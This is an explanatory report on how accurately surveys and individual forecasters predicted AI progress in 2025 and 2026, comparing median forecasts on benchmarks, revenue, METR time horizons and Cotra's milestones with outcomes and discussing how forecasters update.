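Yes-or-no forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. One forecast is very little evidence of skill, so scores are usually averaged over many questions. A forecast that gives only a median date can't be given a Brier score, but a forecaster who also gives quartiles can check whether about half of the events happen between their lower and upper quartile dates.

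Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people who predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
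| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

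The benchmark forecasts were good, with two nearly exact, one too high and two too low. The forecasts for revenue and public concern were off by factors of about two and three, in opposite directions. This fits the dilemma about crisp milestones, because people predicted test scores better than the consequences that make the scores matter. But the comparison includes only two real-world measures, and the revenue figure was already out of date when people answered.

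The same people predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it. The same can happen to any milestone that a company defines and can withdraw.

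Forecasts of METR's time horizon have been both too high and too low. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only about two hours. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 months to seven, probably in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

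The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was too cautious. Its median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. By November, the 27-hour result suggested an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. At the current pace, a system would reach eight hours early in 2027, about three years earlier than the experts' median forecast.

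Mathematics has produced the largest misses. In a 2023 survey, solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions, was among the few tasks researchers expected to take AI well over ten years. An OpenAI model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one during 2025. That forecast had the wrong year and model but was much closer than the survey.

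In January 2026, Cotra made two predictions in each of five areas, one she considered 80% likely and one she considered 20% likely. She assessed them on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Likely by December | Status | Unlikely by December | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' experience at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
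| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

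Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her estimate depends more on how early the mathematics results came than on how many milestones were met. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (five times 0.8 plus five times 0.2), or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. By then there were two clear successes and two arguable ones, so the count alone doesn't show a speedup of that size.

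Several of the verdicts are also debatable. AI agents had proved new theorems, but when Cotra posted about this on X, several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. She counted the prediction as met "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. Two AI models that helped her with the scoring gave different answers about the birthday party. One answered that it had probably happened undocumented, and the other that it had not happened. A rule written beforehand that only documented cases count would have settled the question.

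### Whether results change later forecasts

Forecasters update their predictions, though often by less than the results might suggest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

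The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small changes for nine months of rapid progress, though people who already expected rapid progress had little reason to change their answers.

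Some forecast updates come from changes in measurement. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One reason was the group's switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which has a shorter doubling time. The group also compares events with its AI 2027 scenario. In February the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by its later update the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Between the two estimates, the group dropped some old predictions from the comparison, so part of the rise may come from the change in method.

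Cotra's milestones came early, but she decided not to automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Early success on them is therefore weaker evidence about work that is hard to specify, such as organizing a wedding. Forecasters could learn more from the next set of results by writing down in advance how much reaching each milestone would change their view of the larger question, and whether missing it would change that view equally in the other direction.
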